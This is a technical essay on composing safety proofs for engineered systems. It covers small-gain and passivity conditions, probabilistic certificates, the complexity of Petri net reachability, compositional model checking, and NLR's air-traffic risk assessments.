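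This is a simple case of the small-gain theorem, a classical result in control theory. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. If the product of the gains around a loop is less than one, bounded disturbances produce bounded responses. The slack condition sets a similar limit. However, Capucci and Myers's worked example is a series connection rather than a loop, and they leave practical implementations to later work.

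Passivity makes a different demand. It allows gains of any size as long as the connection conserves power. Consider

dx/dt = −x − 10y

dy/dt = −y + 10x

The product of the gains is 100, so the small-gain theorem does not apply. But in the rate of change of x² + y², the terms −20xy and +20xy cancel, leaving −2(x² + y²), so the system settles quickly.

The cancellation depends on timing. If y takes more than about 0.02 seconds to affect x, the two terms no longer match closely enough and the oscillations grow. The same weakness made the imitation spring unstable under a digital controller. The small-gain theorem still holds with a delay of any length, because a delay changes when a signal arrives but not how large it is. However, the theorem limits how strongly the parts can act on each other. An engineer might therefore use passivity for two machines on one shaft and the small-gain theorem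 for two controllers that communicate over a slow network.

### Adding up probabilities

Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, each of which breaks its guarantee at most once in a million years on average. If the plant can fail only when some part does, it fails at most

1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000

times a year, or once in a thousand years. This calculation uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one event is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The events need not be independent. If one flood can break a hundred pumps at once, the failures overlap, which only makes the true figure smaller than the sum.

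The union bound works well with assume-guarantee reasoning. Until something fails, every part meets its guarantee, so every assumption holds. The first part to fail therefore does so while its surroundings are behaving as assumed, and its own bound covers that case. But the argument works only if the bound holds for all behavior of the surroundings that the assumption allows. A pump that fails once in a million years under a typical load might fail within a month under the heaviest load that the controller's guarantee permits.

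The failure allowance for each part shrinks as the number of parts grows. To keep a 1,000-part plant to one failure in a million years, an engineer would need each part to fail at most once in a billion years. The union bound also doesn't account for backups. Suppose each of two generators is out of action 1 per cent of the time, and the plant loses power only if both are. Without further information, we can conclude only that the plant loses power at most 1 per cent of the time. Multiplying to get 0.01 per cent requires the failures to be independent, which they wouldn't be if the generators shared a fuel line.

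### Supermartingale certificates

The bound for a single part has to come from somewhere. For a system that moves at random, it can come from a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced a version for tasks in which a system must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. The certificate is a function V of the state, together with a number λ greater than 1, such that

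- V is never negative,
- V is at most 1 at every starting state,
- V is at least λ at every unsafe state, and
- until the system reaches the target or V exceeds λ, V falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step.

The system then reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. The average of V never exceeds 1, so V reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ. If the probability were higher, those cases alone would raise the average above 1. V also keeps falling on average but can't go below zero, so the system must eventually reach either the target or the unsafe region.

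For example, imagine a supplier with three orders waiting. At each step the supplier completes an order with probability 2/3 or receives a new one with probability 1/3. The target is an empty queue, and the unsafe region starts at 13 orders. Let V = 1.5ⁿ⁻³, where n is the number of orders. The expected next value is V multiplied by

(2/3)/1.5 + (1/3) × 1.5 ≈ 0.944

so V falls on average. It starts at 1 and would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, at 13 orders. The queue therefore empties before it reaches 13 orders with probability at least 1 − 1/57.7, or 98.3 per cent.

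Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, proved a tighter bound. If V falls on average to γ times its value at each step, and the system needs at least N steps to become unsafe, the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ. For the queue, γ is 0.944 and N is 10, which raises the guarantee to 99.0 per cent, though the exact probability is above 99.9 per cent. In one of their own comparisons, proving a success rate of about 99.9 per cent requires a λ of roughly 100 instead of 1,000, which makes a suitable V easier to find.

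Žikelić and colleagues then used these certificates to split up a long task. In their experiment, an agent must cross a three-by-three grid of rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbs every step. An agent controlled by a neural network trained on the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and the earlier method could not certify any controller for the full task. The new algorithm divides the journey into legs between the centres of rooms. It trains a controller for each leg, spends up to four hours per leg searching for a certificate, and looks for the certified route with the best overall guarantee.

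Three legs with guarantees of about 72, 62 and 75 per cent gave a guarantee of 33 per cent for the whole journey. Multiplying them is valid because each guarantee holds from every point in the area where its leg begins, however the agent got there. The starting areas therefore act as interfaces in time, connecting each leg to the next.

A 33 per cent guarantee is far too weak for a safety case, but it is also pessimistic. None of the trajectories that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the three certified controllers entered an unsafe area. Still, the guarantee weakens quickly as the chain gets longer. Ten legs at 75 per cent each would give an overall guarantee of less than 6 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent overall would require about 99.9 per cent for each leg. The method also requires a known equation for the system and a known distribution for the noise, so it does not cover the sets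 of distributions that Dalrymple and colleagues want in a world model.

These certificates join tasks that one agent carries out in turn. Parts that run at the same time raise a different problem, because the random behaviour of one can push up the V of another. Capucci and Myers plan to bring supermartingales into their framework. They point to work from 2024 and 2025 by Alessandro Abate, Mirco Giacobbe, Diptarko Roy and others that extends such certificates to a broad class of properties over time, including "every order is eventually delivered". In that work, a small automaton runs alongside the system and tracks the property. Capucci and Myers state that some of the resulting certificates can take the form of maps on the original system, without the automaton, which may make them suitable for assume-guarantee reasoning. They leave that reasoning to future work.

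### A path that neither part contains

Composition can also miss behaviour. Let two Petri nets, P and Q, share the places y₁, y₂ and y₃. Each transition moves one token:

```
net P:   x  → y1        y2 → y3
net Q:   y1 → y2        y3 → z
```

A token that starts at x in the joined net can go to y₁, y₂, y₃ and then z. To look for this path part by part, we list what each net can do alone. P can carry n tokens from x to y₁, leaving none at y₂ or y₃. Q can carry n tokens from y₃ to z, if it starts with none at y₁ or y₂. The two lists agree at the shared places only when n is zero, so composing them shows only that zero tokens at x can become zero tokens at z. The path from x to z is lost because it goes from P to Q, back to P and then to Q again.

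Baez and Master use a net of this shape to show that their reachability semantics is only lax, and the vaccine batch in the previous section has the same structure. The composed list can omit paths, so it can show that a goal is achievable but not that a danger is unreachable. Assume-guarantee reasoning errs in the opposite direction because it allows for everything the assumption permits the surroundings to do, including things they never do, so it rejected the safe tank with a separate gauge.

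*Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) aims to describe such gaps in more detail than whether a system composes. It distinguishes two kinds of obstruction. In the first, the whole has a behaviour that no combination of the parts' behaviours produces. In the second, different combinations produce the same behaviour. The paper puts each kind in its own ordered collection, with the most basic obstructions at the bottom. For reachability, only the first kind can occur. The paper's example, a graph with the same zigzag path, has exactly one obstruction, the missing route from start to finish.

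They also track how changing a part affects an obstruction. In their graph, merging the equivalents of y₁ and y₃ removes the obstruction, since a token at y₁ is then also at y₃ and can go straight to z. Composing the lists now gives the correct answer for the simplified net. But for the vaccine batch, this merge would treat an untested batch and a packed one as the same. The simplified model would allow delivery without a test, so we could never use it to prove that every delivered batch had passed one.

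Puca and colleagues describe their examples as proofs of concept and note that their collections contain only information already in the functors and categories. For reachability, an engineer would have to know what the whole net can do before listing what the analysis of the parts missed. So the theory can explain why composition fails, but so far it does not offer a way to check a large net with less computation.

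Another approach is to restrict the nets. Baez and Master call an open net "one-way" if no transition puts tokens into its input places or takes tokens from its output places. They conjecture that for one-way nets, composing the lists gives exactly the right answer. This is plausible because, if nothing returns from Q to P, we can rearrange any sequence of firings so that all of P's come first, and then a single handover is enough.

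Master (2020), in *The Open Algebraic Path Problem*, proved a related result for a family of problems that includes finding the shortest route through a network. Suppose two road networks meet at a border, and every route crosses it once. The shortest distance from a point a in one network to a point c in the other is then the minimum, over all border crossings b, of the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. This rule is a form of matrix multiplication. If a route may cross the border several times, the rule can miss a shorter route that zigzags between the networks. Master showed that the rule is exact when, roughly speaking, no road leads into an entrance or out of an exit.

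Few control systems are one-way. In the nitrogen supply, orders go from the customer to the supplier and liquid comes back. A controller likewise needs feedback from its tank to be useful. Libkind and Myers accept that composition often recovers only some of a system's behaviour and suggest studying the difference.

### Properties that each step preserves

An invariant still holds along the zigzag path, because every firing in a joined net belongs to one of the original nets. If each net preserves a weighted total of tokens, and both use the same weights for the shared places, then every firing preserves the total, in whatever order the firings happen. P and Q each preserve the total number of tokens, so the joined net does too.

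The nitrogen supply shows how far this can go. Its customer and supplier share the places for liquid, empty space, order permits and waiting orders. Each team can check its own columns of the earlier table to prove that liquid plus empty space remains 54, so the tank never overflows. They can also prove separately that the original ordering rule never lets the liquid rise above its starting level of 42. The number of loads on order is 2 minus the number of permits, so the sum used in the earlier proof involves only shared places:

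liquid + 12 × (2 − permits)

The customer's team checks that draws and boil-off lower this sum and that an order never leaves it above 39. The supplier's team checks that dispatches and deliveries leave the sum unchanged, and neither team needs the other's net to do its checks.

Freedom from deadlock does not follow in this way, because it requires that some transition is always enabled, and a transition in one net may need tokens that only the other net can supply. Under the faulty ordering rule, the customer's net is stuck only because no delivery comes, and the supplier's net only because no order comes. In general, a property is easiest to prove part by part if every step of every part preserves it, and harder if it depends on several parts working together.

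| Property of the whole | What makes it compose | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A total stays constant | Each part preserves it, with the same weights at shared places | Many safety limits do not depend on a constant total |
| Stored energy grows no faster than supplied energy | Each part is passive and the connection conserves power | Delays can break it |
| The state never leaves a safe set | The other parts' guarantees and the outside assumption imply each part's assumption | Someone must find the conditions, and a safe system may fail the check |
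| The state stays near an equilibrium | Each part's decay outweighs the effect of the connections | Parts can act on one another only weakly, or someone must prove that their effects cancel |
| Failure is rare | Each part's bound holds for all permitted surroundings | Each part's allowance shrinks as the system grows |
| A state can be reached | Tokens cross each boundary only once | No feedback, or else a record of every process |
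| Something eventually happens | The parts' promises do not depend on one another in a circle | A separate proof of progress |

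## How large a model can be checked?

How large a model can be checked depends on whether an engineer wants to simulate it, compute a probability from it, or prove a property of it, because the computation these tasks need grows with model size at very different rates. A laptop can easily simulate the earlier system of 30 components, though no computer could list its 10³⁰ joint states.

### Simulating, computing and proving

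A simulation stores only the current state of each component and updates it as events occur. The memory and time a run needs therefore depend on the number of components and events, not on the number of joint states. The number of runs depends on the precision the engineer wants. Estimating a probability near one half to within a percentage point takes about 10,000 runs, regardless of how many components the model has.

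To compute a probability without sampling, a program normally needs a value for every state. Let p(s) be the probability that the system eventually fails if it starts in state s. This is 1 if s is itself a failure and 0 if no failure can follow from s. For every other state,

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) p(s′)

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum covers all states s′. This gives one linear equation per state, and a computer can solve such equations in polynomial time. But a billion states take up 8 gigabytes for the values of p alone, before the program stores any transitions. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching*, put the limit for standard methods at about 10⁸ states, because larger models don't fit in memory. Eight components with ten states each already reach that limit.

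Programs can shrink a model before solving it. Suppose the specification is that every request eventually gets a reply. A request followed by a reply leaves the same obligations as a reply alone, so a program can merge the two steps into one. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) uses this idea to make Storm, a leading probabilistic model checker, up to 18 times faster. Each new ten-state component multiplies the number of states by ten, so this speedup offsets little more than one extra component.

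A proof may not require enumerating the states. In the nitrogen net, showing that liquid plus empty space always equals 54 took one check on each of five columns, and the same five checks would work for a tank of 54 million units. The work needed to check a proof depends on its length. Finding the proof usually takes more work, and how long that will take is hard to predict.

### Simulating rare events

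Simulation works poorly for the accidents that matter most in a safety case, such as mid-air collisions, which ARIA describes as too rare to observe in testing. If the probability of a collision is 10⁻⁹ per flight, a billion simulated flights will contain one collision on average, and more than a third of the time they will contain none. Estimating the probability to within about 10 per cent requires around 100 collisions, or 100 billion flights, which would take about three years to simulate at a thousand flights per second.

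Splitting methods reduce this cost by dividing the path to an accident into stages. An engineer might choose a series of shrinking distances between two aircraft. The program simulates many flights, saves those that reach the first distance, and starts new runs from the saved states to see how many reach the next. If a fraction pᵢ succeeds at stage i, the estimate is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Nine stages, each with a success rate of one in ten, give an overall probability of 10⁻⁹. With 10,000 runs per stage, or 90,000 in all, the typical error would be about 9 per cent if the runs were independent. Ordinary simulation would need more than 100 billion runs to match that.

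The estimate depends on choosing stages that suit the way the accident happens. Suppose nearly all collisions involve a radio that fails before take-off, which happens on one flight in a million, and one in a thousand of those flights ends in a collision. There is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of the 10,000 flights in the first stage has a failed radio. If none does, every later stage restarts from aircraft with working radios, so the estimate will be far too low, and the spread of the results will not reveal the error. An engineer who suspects the radio can add a stage for it, but cannot add one for a cause that nobody has thought of. Splitting can therefore give good evidence about a rare event, but it does not prove that the probability is below ε.

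### The worst cases for Petri nets

Deciding whether a plain Petri net can reach at least a given number of tokens, a problem called coverability, is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, solving it requires memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net, and it is as hard as any problem solvable with that much memory.

Even a small net can be hard to check, because it can simulate a very large counter. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014) describes Richard Lipton's construction, in which a net of size n² simulates a counter that goes up to 2^(2ⁿ). With n = 6, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If an error occurs only when the counter reaches its limit, a step-by-step search has to go through the whole count to find it. *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems* (2025) gives a matching upper limit. If a net can cover the target, it can do so within a number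 of firings that is doubly exponential in the number of places. A program could in principle try every sequence up to that length, but the algorithm based on this idea is not useful in practice.

Reachability, where the target is an exact marking, is harder still. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (Leroux and Schmitz, 2019) showed that the Ackermann function is enough to bound the computation needed, and *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski, 2021) showed that no essentially lower bound is possible. Repeated doubling gives powers of two, and repeated powers give towers such as 2^(2^(2^2)), which is 65,536. A tower with one more 2 has nearly 20,000 digits. Repeating the tower operation gives a function that grows even faster, and so on. The Ackermann function moves to a faster operation each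 time its input increases, so it eventually overtakes all of them. Less computation is needed if the number of places is fixed, but *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) notes that a significant gap remains between the best upper and lower bounds.

SDCPNs exceed even this limit because their inhibitor arcs can test whether a place is empty. With such arcs and unlimited tokens, a net can simulate any computer program. Reachability is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every net whether a given state can be reached.

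### Why ordinary nets are easier

Engineers rarely build nets that count to 10¹⁹. The gas-supply net has at most 275 markings, so its worst-case complexity class doesn't matter. Even nets with no limit on their tokens may be practical to check. *Occam's Razor Applied to the Petri Net Coverability Problem* (2016) compared two programs on 143 coverability questions. QCover took 10,318 seconds in total, or about 72 per question, and ICover took 5,517, or about 39 per question.

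Both programs first try quick ways to show that an error cannot happen. QCover lets transitions fire by fractions, such as half a delivery. Allowing fractions makes the problem much easier and can only add behaviour, so if the error is impossible with fractions, it is impossible in the original net. ICover uses invariants, such as the fixed total of liquid and empty space, to rule out markings before searching backwards from the error.

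The benchmark covers only questions that QCover solved, so it doesn't show how often such methods fail. Practitioners have avoided exact reachability in nets with infinitely many markings, so it has remained mostly a theoretical subject. The worst-case results are a good reason to limit the number of tokens and to ask about coverability where possible, but an engineer can't determine from them whether a particular net is too hard.

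### Checking a Petri net in pieces

A limit on tokens makes the search finite, but it can still be very long. *Compositional model checking of concurrent systems, with Petri nets* (Sobociński, 2016) gives the example of an n-bit binary counter, which needs 2ⁿ − 1 firings to go from all zeros to all ones. A 100-bit counter would need about 10³⁰ firings, yet anyone who understands how one bit works can see that the counter will reach all ones.

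*Reachability via Compositionality in Petri nets* (Sobociński and Stephens, 2013) describes a program that exploits this kind of regularity. The program works on nets whose places hold at most one token, and cuts them at transitions rather than places. For each part, it builds an automaton that records which sequences of firings at the cut allow the part to reach its own target marking. It then removes the part's internal steps, reduces the automaton to the smallest one with the same behaviour at the cut, and joins it to the next part's automaton. *Compositional Reachability in Petri Nets* (Rathke, Sobociński and Stephens, 2014) develops the approach further.

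In the earlier nets P and Q, joining lists of start and end markings missed a path that crossed the boundary three times. The automata avoid this mistake because they record the whole sequence of crossings, but an automaton may be much larger than a list.

One test used a queue of n slots. Items enter at one end and move along one slot at a time, and the question is whether every slot can be full at once. The program joined the slots in three different orders:

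| Slots | Firings needed | From the entrance | Balanced halves | From the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 136 | under 0.001 s | 0.008 s | 0.020 s |
| 128 | 8,256 | under 0.001 s | 3.0 s | 12.6 s |
| 256 | 32,896 | under 0.001 s | 74.7 s | no result |
| 65,536 | 2,147,516,416 | 0.228 s | no result | no result |

The supply at the entrance can deliver any number of items. A supply followed by one slot can also deliver any number of items and still end with its slot full, so the program can replace the pair with the supply alone. It stores this result and reuses it for every other slot. If the program starts at the exit instead, the automaton has to record how many slots still need an item, so it grows with each join.

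Repetition helped in the same way with the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which people around a table share forks and may all get stuck. Checking for deadlock took 3.8 seconds with four philosophers and 3.7 seconds with 1,024, because all rows of three or more philosophers behave the same at their ends.

Narrow interfaces matter just as much. If ten transitions cross a cut, each automaton may have to distinguish up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) combinations of transitions firing together. With 40 transitions, the maximum is about a trillion. Sobociński and Stephens also tried nets with a transition between every pair of places. Any cut through such a net crosses many transitions, and their program failed to finish even on very small examples that they had divided by hand.

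Finding a good division can take a long time. For a tree-shaped net with 1,023 places, the program took 452 seconds to find one and about a hundredth of a second to do the check. A world model built from separate parts would already have a division, which is an advantage of open-systems mathematics, but boundaries chosen to suit the modelling teams may not work well for checking.

### Markov decision processes with entrances and exits

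Similar methods can compute probabilities. A Markov decision process is a model in which someone chooses an action in each state and chance determines the next state. The chooser may be a controller, or a person whose behaviour the modeller does not want to assign probabilities to. In the second case, the maximum probability of failure is a worst-case bound, which is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues want from a world model.

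Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, build these processes from parts with entrances and exits. String diagrams are the wiring diagrams that category theorists use for such connections. Suppose a robot can leave room A through door 1 or door 2, and each door leads to a different part of room B. Its chance of reaching a goal in B is

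P(door 1) × P(goal from door 1) + P(door 2) × P(goal from door 2)

A later paper by the same group gives figures for a case like this. One strategy in A leads to door 1 with probability 0.2 and door 2 with probability 0.7. A second strategy leads to them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. If B's probabilities of reaching the goal are 0.8 from door 1 and 0.3 from door 2, the first strategy succeeds with probability 0.37 and the second with probability 0.54, so the robot should choose the second. If B's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7 instead, the first strategy is better, with a success probability of 0.53 compared with 0.26.

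A program that analyses A without knowing B must therefore keep both strategies. If A had only one exit, the program could keep just the best strategy, but with more exits the number of useful trade-offs can grow rapidly. Watanabe and colleagues found that, in practice, this method is limited to parts with at most about three exits.

Within that limit, the 2023 program solved models with 10⁸ to 10⁹ states in 6 to 130 seconds on a laptop. One of them describes a patrol through tasks, rooms, floors, buildings and a neighbourhood. Much of the speed came from repeated parts in the models. When Watanabe and colleagues gave identical parts different names, so the program treated them as distinct, the time for one patrol model rose from 21 seconds to 42 and then 83. A plant with 10⁸ states and no repeated parts would therefore be a much harder test.

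Dividing a model too finely can also make checking it slower. PRISM, an established program, took about a minute to check an undivided model of 50 batches of data packets, with 250,000 states. Treating each batch as one part reduced this to between one and three seconds. With the batches divided into individual states, the new program did not finish within the 20-minute time limit.

The 2024 algorithm works backwards from the goal, so it usually has a value for each exit before it analyses a part. It also stores its answers and uses them to bound the answers to similar questions. This let it solve a model with 6.6 × 10⁸ states in 273 seconds, where both the whole-model method and the group's earlier method ran out of memory. But the whole-model method was faster on a model with 3.4 million states, taking 126 seconds against 187 for the best of the new variants. There is no proof that the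 new algorithm always finishes, and it uses floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors can make a bound wrong. Exact arithmetic was up to 100 times slower. A certificate would require either exact arithmetic or a separate check of the answer.

van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, consider a simpler kind of question, such as whether a robot can make sure, with probability one, that it keeps returning to its charger forever. Here only the possible exits matter, not their exact probabilities. Their simpler algorithm can take exponential time in the number of exits but only polynomial time in the number of parts, and a more elaborate one is polynomial in both. It cannot check a limit such as "at most one failure in a million", which depends on exact probabilities.

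All three methods join parts that take turns, like the rooms a robot visits, but in the nitrogen supply the tank, the tanker and the factory all operate at once. Watanabe and colleagues believe that checking such systems would require much more information about each part than its exit probabilities, so their results with 10⁹ states do not apply to most supply chains or power grids.

### Neural certificates

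Models with real-valued data have no list of states to divide up, but a neural network can serve as their certificate, for example as the Lyapunov function or supermartingale of the previous section. Nora Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's programme thesis presents such certificates as a way to handle systems for which nobody could write a certificate by hand. Training finds a candidate, and a separate program then checks it, which takes far less work than the training.

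A check that takes less computation can still take a lot. The certificate must satisfy its conditions at every point of a continuous region, but a program can test only finitely many points. The method that Žikelić and colleagues used for their grid of rooms therefore requires the certificate's value to fall by more than a set margin at each of many closely spaced test points. If there is a known limit on how steeply the value can vary, and the margin is met at every test point, then the value also falls everywhere in between.

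That experiment had two variables, the coordinates of the agent's position. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need 10¹². A drone has about twelve variables for its position, orientation and motion, so its grid would need about 10²⁴ points. Checking them at a billion points per second would take about 30 million years. Better checkers save time by refining the grid only where the margin is too small, but in the worst case the checking time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

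This gives another reason to divide a system. Suppose the drone could be divided into six parts, each with two of the twelve variables and one incoming signal. The six grids would have a million points each, or six million in all. Each extra signal would multiply a part's grid by 100, so narrow interfaces are as valuable here as they are for Petri nets. Dividing the drone only helps if the six certificates can be combined.

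### What AI provers change

AI has made mathematical proofs much easier to find, including proofs written for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

Such provers could take over much of the work in earlier sections, such as finding the right weighted total for a Petri net, the right assumption for a tank, or the weight of 18 that lets two Lyapunov functions be combined. An AI can try thousands of candidates and discard those that fail the check. AI provers also weaken one argument for composition, which is that it avoids redoing the proof about a whole plant when one pump changes. Avoiding this matters less if an AI can redo the proof overnight. The argument from size is unaffected, and dividing a plant into parts lets many AI provers work on separate problems at once.

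Success in mathematics may not transfer fully to engineering models. A theorem in a research paper usually has a short statement and a proof that depends on a few difficult ideas. A statement about a power grid could include thousands of pages of equipment data, with a proof that is long but mostly routine.

Some limits apply to any prover, however capable. Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete, so it falls outside NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a fixed program can check quickly. For some nets, then, a "yes" answer has no such certificate. No method, AI or otherwise, can settle every reachability question for SDCPNs. Particular systems may still have short proofs, and engineers can design systems with that in mind.

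A faster prover does not correct a wrong model either. An AI could prove in Lean that the faulty ordering rule is very unlikely to cause a deadlock, but the proof would still rely on the assumption that the factory never closes for a holiday. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

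## What have engineers used these formalisms for?

Engineers have used bond graphs and Petri nets for decades, more often to design or simulate systems than to prove them safe. Some have used them to estimate accident risk, which is closer to what Dalrymple and colleagues want but still isn't a proof. The strongest precedent of this kind comes from air traffic. *Dynamically Coloured Petri Nets for Air Traffic Management Safety Purposes* (Everdij, Blom and Klompstra, 1997), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, described a predecessor of the SDCPN in which token data change continuously but without random noise.

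### Air traffic without controllers

The European project iFly studied a plan to make pilots, rather than controllers on the ground, responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Some researchers believed this could work with far more traffic than Europe had, while others doubted that it could be safe over Europe at all. In *Final Report on Accident Risk Assessment of the A3 operation*, Blom and Bakker (2011) built an SDCPN of the plan to find out how much traffic it could handle.

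Under the plan, each aircraft broadcasts its position and intended route by radio, and an onboard system checks for conflicts in two layers. The planning layer looks ten minutes ahead for routes that come within 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) of each other. Aircraft nearer their destination have priority, and the others must plan around them. The tactical layer looks three minutes ahead, and any aircraft due to pass within 3 nautical miles of another must turn without waiting for the other to act.

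The model has 43 kinds of local Petri net, each for something small, such as an engine, a satellite receiver or a pilot's current goal. Each aircraft has its own copy of 40 of them and all aircraft share the other three, so eight aircraft need 323 nets. Experts on each subject can design a local net without thinking about the rest, and the modellers connect the nets afterwards. One net for the pilot has a careful mode and a hurried mode that gets more done but produces more errors. Connecting so many nets led to duplicated transitions and diagrams cluttered with arrows, and Everdij, Klompstra and colleagues worked out remedies for both in *Compositional Specification of a Multi-agent System*.

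With eight aircraft, the model has about 10¹¹⁵ combinations of discrete states, and its tokens carry up to 9,088 real numbers. No program could calculate a probability for every state, so Blom and Bakker simulated the model. They translated the nets into an ordinary programming language and tested the code piece by piece. They used a splitting method of the kind described in the previous section to reach rare events. The SDCPN formalism guarantees the strong Markov property, one of the conditions under which the method's estimates converge on the model's true probabilities.

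In the simplest test, two aircraft flew head-on towards each other from 320 km apart. With the conflict system switched off, 7 per cent of the encounters ended in a collision. With it on, the aircraft came within 3 nautical miles of each other in about one encounter in 5,000, and the probability of a collision fell to about one in a million. Equipment failures caused the remaining risk. Making the equipment ten times as reliable cut the collision probability tenfold, whereas halving the pilots' reaction times made little difference.

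### An estimate without a simulated collision

The more important test used traffic three times as dense as in the busiest European airspace of 2005. Eight aircraft flew in a box 62 nautical miles square, with copies of the box on every side to simulate endless traffic. The simulations ran on two workstations for 18 days, and no two aircraft came within 2 nautical miles of each other in any of them.

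Collisions may still have been possible, because the method can miss an accident that begins with a rare equipment failure, like the failed radio in the earlier splitting example. A more elaborate version had handled such failures for two aircraft, but nobody had yet extended it to many. Blom and Bakker therefore ran ordinary simulations in which the broadcast network had already failed, then multiplied the resulting probabilities by one in a million, their assumed probability of such a failure.

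They compared the result with a target based on the limit set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, which is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each of three directions of collision. They divided this by four, because the simulated traffic was four times the 1999 level and they did not want the number of accidents to grow with it. The simulation covered two of the three directions, so the target was

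2 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ / 4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

The estimated risk was about five times as high, or roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Blom and Bakker concluded that the plan could safely handle this traffic if the network failed one-fifth as often as they had assumed, or if the aircraft's last-minute collision-avoidance system improved by the same factor.

That conclusion depends heavily on the scaled figure, which includes only one kind of failure. In the head-on test, the conflict system left 14 millionths of the original collision risk. The network was down in only one case in a million, so other failures must have caused most of the remaining risk. If those failures matter as much in dense traffic, the true figure for the model could be well above 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

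The model also leaves out weather, vertical manoeuvres and the existing collision-avoidance system. *Development, validation and application of stochastically and dynamically coloured Petri net model* covers the collision-avoidance system with a separate SDCPN. A later paper, *Emergent Behaviour of Trajectory Based Operations Under Very High En-route Traffic Demand*, attributes the good results of self-separation to the planning and tactical layers working together. This is encouraging for the design but complicates a compositional proof, because a property that emerges from two layers may not follow from separate guarantees about each.

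### How NLR assessed its assumptions

The self-separation model has 164 parameters, such as failure rates and reaction times. Blom and Bakker took the parameter values from published data and expert interviews, then varied six groups of parameters. The results were most sensitive to equipment dependability and to the distance at which the tactical layer intervenes. Increasing that distance from 3 to 5 nautical miles greatly reduced the number of close approaches.

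Blom and Bakker acknowledged that the only experts who had reviewed the model had helped to build it, that nobody had compared its parts with data not used to build it, and that the analysis of bias and uncertainty was incomplete. They did not claim that the model was equal to a real operation.

NLR had already shown what a fuller assessment involves. In *Structured assessment of bias and uncertainty in Monte Carlo simulated accident risk*, Everdij, Blom and Stroeve (2006) examined a hypothetical route on which two streams of aircraft fly in opposite directions at the same height. Using a dynamically coloured Petri net, they estimated the safe distance between the streams at about 25 km. They listed every assumption they could identify: 89 parameter values and 73 others, including numerical approximations and hazards missing from the model.

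For each parameter, they estimated how uncertain its value was and how strongly it affected the risk. If a value is known only to within a factor of 2.25, and a 1 per cent change in it changes the risk by half a per cent, then the risk is uncertain by a factor of √2.25, or 1.5. Two independent uncertainties of this size combine to a factor of about 1.8, rather than 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, because the errors often partly cancel.

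The other assumptions are harder to express as numbers. Experts estimated the probability p that each one was false, and the factor q by which the risk would change if it was. The expected risk is then multiplied by

1 + p(q − 1)

For example, the model assumed that a pilot's working mode does not depend on the state of the aircraft's equipment. The experts' ratings correspond to a p of about 0.4 and a q of about 2.25, which raises the expected risk by half. Other corrections lowered it. The largest was made because real routes normally keep opposite streams of traffic at different heights.

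Overall, the expected risk was 3.5 times lower than the model's estimate, so the streams could perhaps be 4 km closer together. But the 95 per cent interval ran from 12.2 times below the expected risk to 4.5 times above it. At 25 km spacing, the model's estimate just met the safety target, so the upper end of the interval exceeded the target by almost 30 per cent.

Few engineering models are analysed this carefully, and a safety case for an AI controller would need a similar analysis. The analysis still depends on judgement. Everdij and colleagues treated parameter errors as independent, and they let the 73 other assumptions shift the interval but not widen it. A hazard that nobody listed could not affect the result.

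NLR has continued to use accelerated simulation. Stroeve and Bakker (2021), in *D(emo)-CRAT Demonstration and Final Report*, applied it to drones and air taxis over an urban area south of Paris, as a demonstration for a larger risk-assessment tool. All these studies estimate risk, but none proves a bound that holds for every permitted failure rate and human action.

### Passivity on real machines

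Engineers have used bond graphs mainly for design and simulation. The modelling program 20-sim, which originated at the University of Twente, lets an engineer draw a machine as a bond graph, simulate it and generate code for its controller. Lohmayer and colleagues use their own diagrams in a similar way, to specify models rather than verify them. In one example, they build a fluid model from models of its energy, heat conduction and viscosity, then reuse it in a model of an electrically conducting fluid.

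Roboticists have gone further, because a robot can become unstable when it touches people or objects. In 2002, Blake Hannaford and Jee-Hwan Ryu addressed this problem for a haptic device, a motorised handle through which a user feels virtual objects. A virtual wall is an imitation spring, so it can produce surplus energy between sensor readings, as the motor's imitation spring did earlier.

Hannaford and Ryu's program tracks the energy flowing into and out of a virtual wall. At each reading, it multiplies force by velocity and by the time since the last reading, then adds the result to a running total. If the total is negative, the wall has given out more energy than it took in, and the program adds just enough damping to absorb the difference. This keeps the wall passive whatever equations describe it, provided that the readings come quickly enough and the motor can supply the damping force.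 On a real device called Excalibur, contact remained stable with walls stiffer than 100 newtons per millimetre, or with delays of 15 milliseconds.

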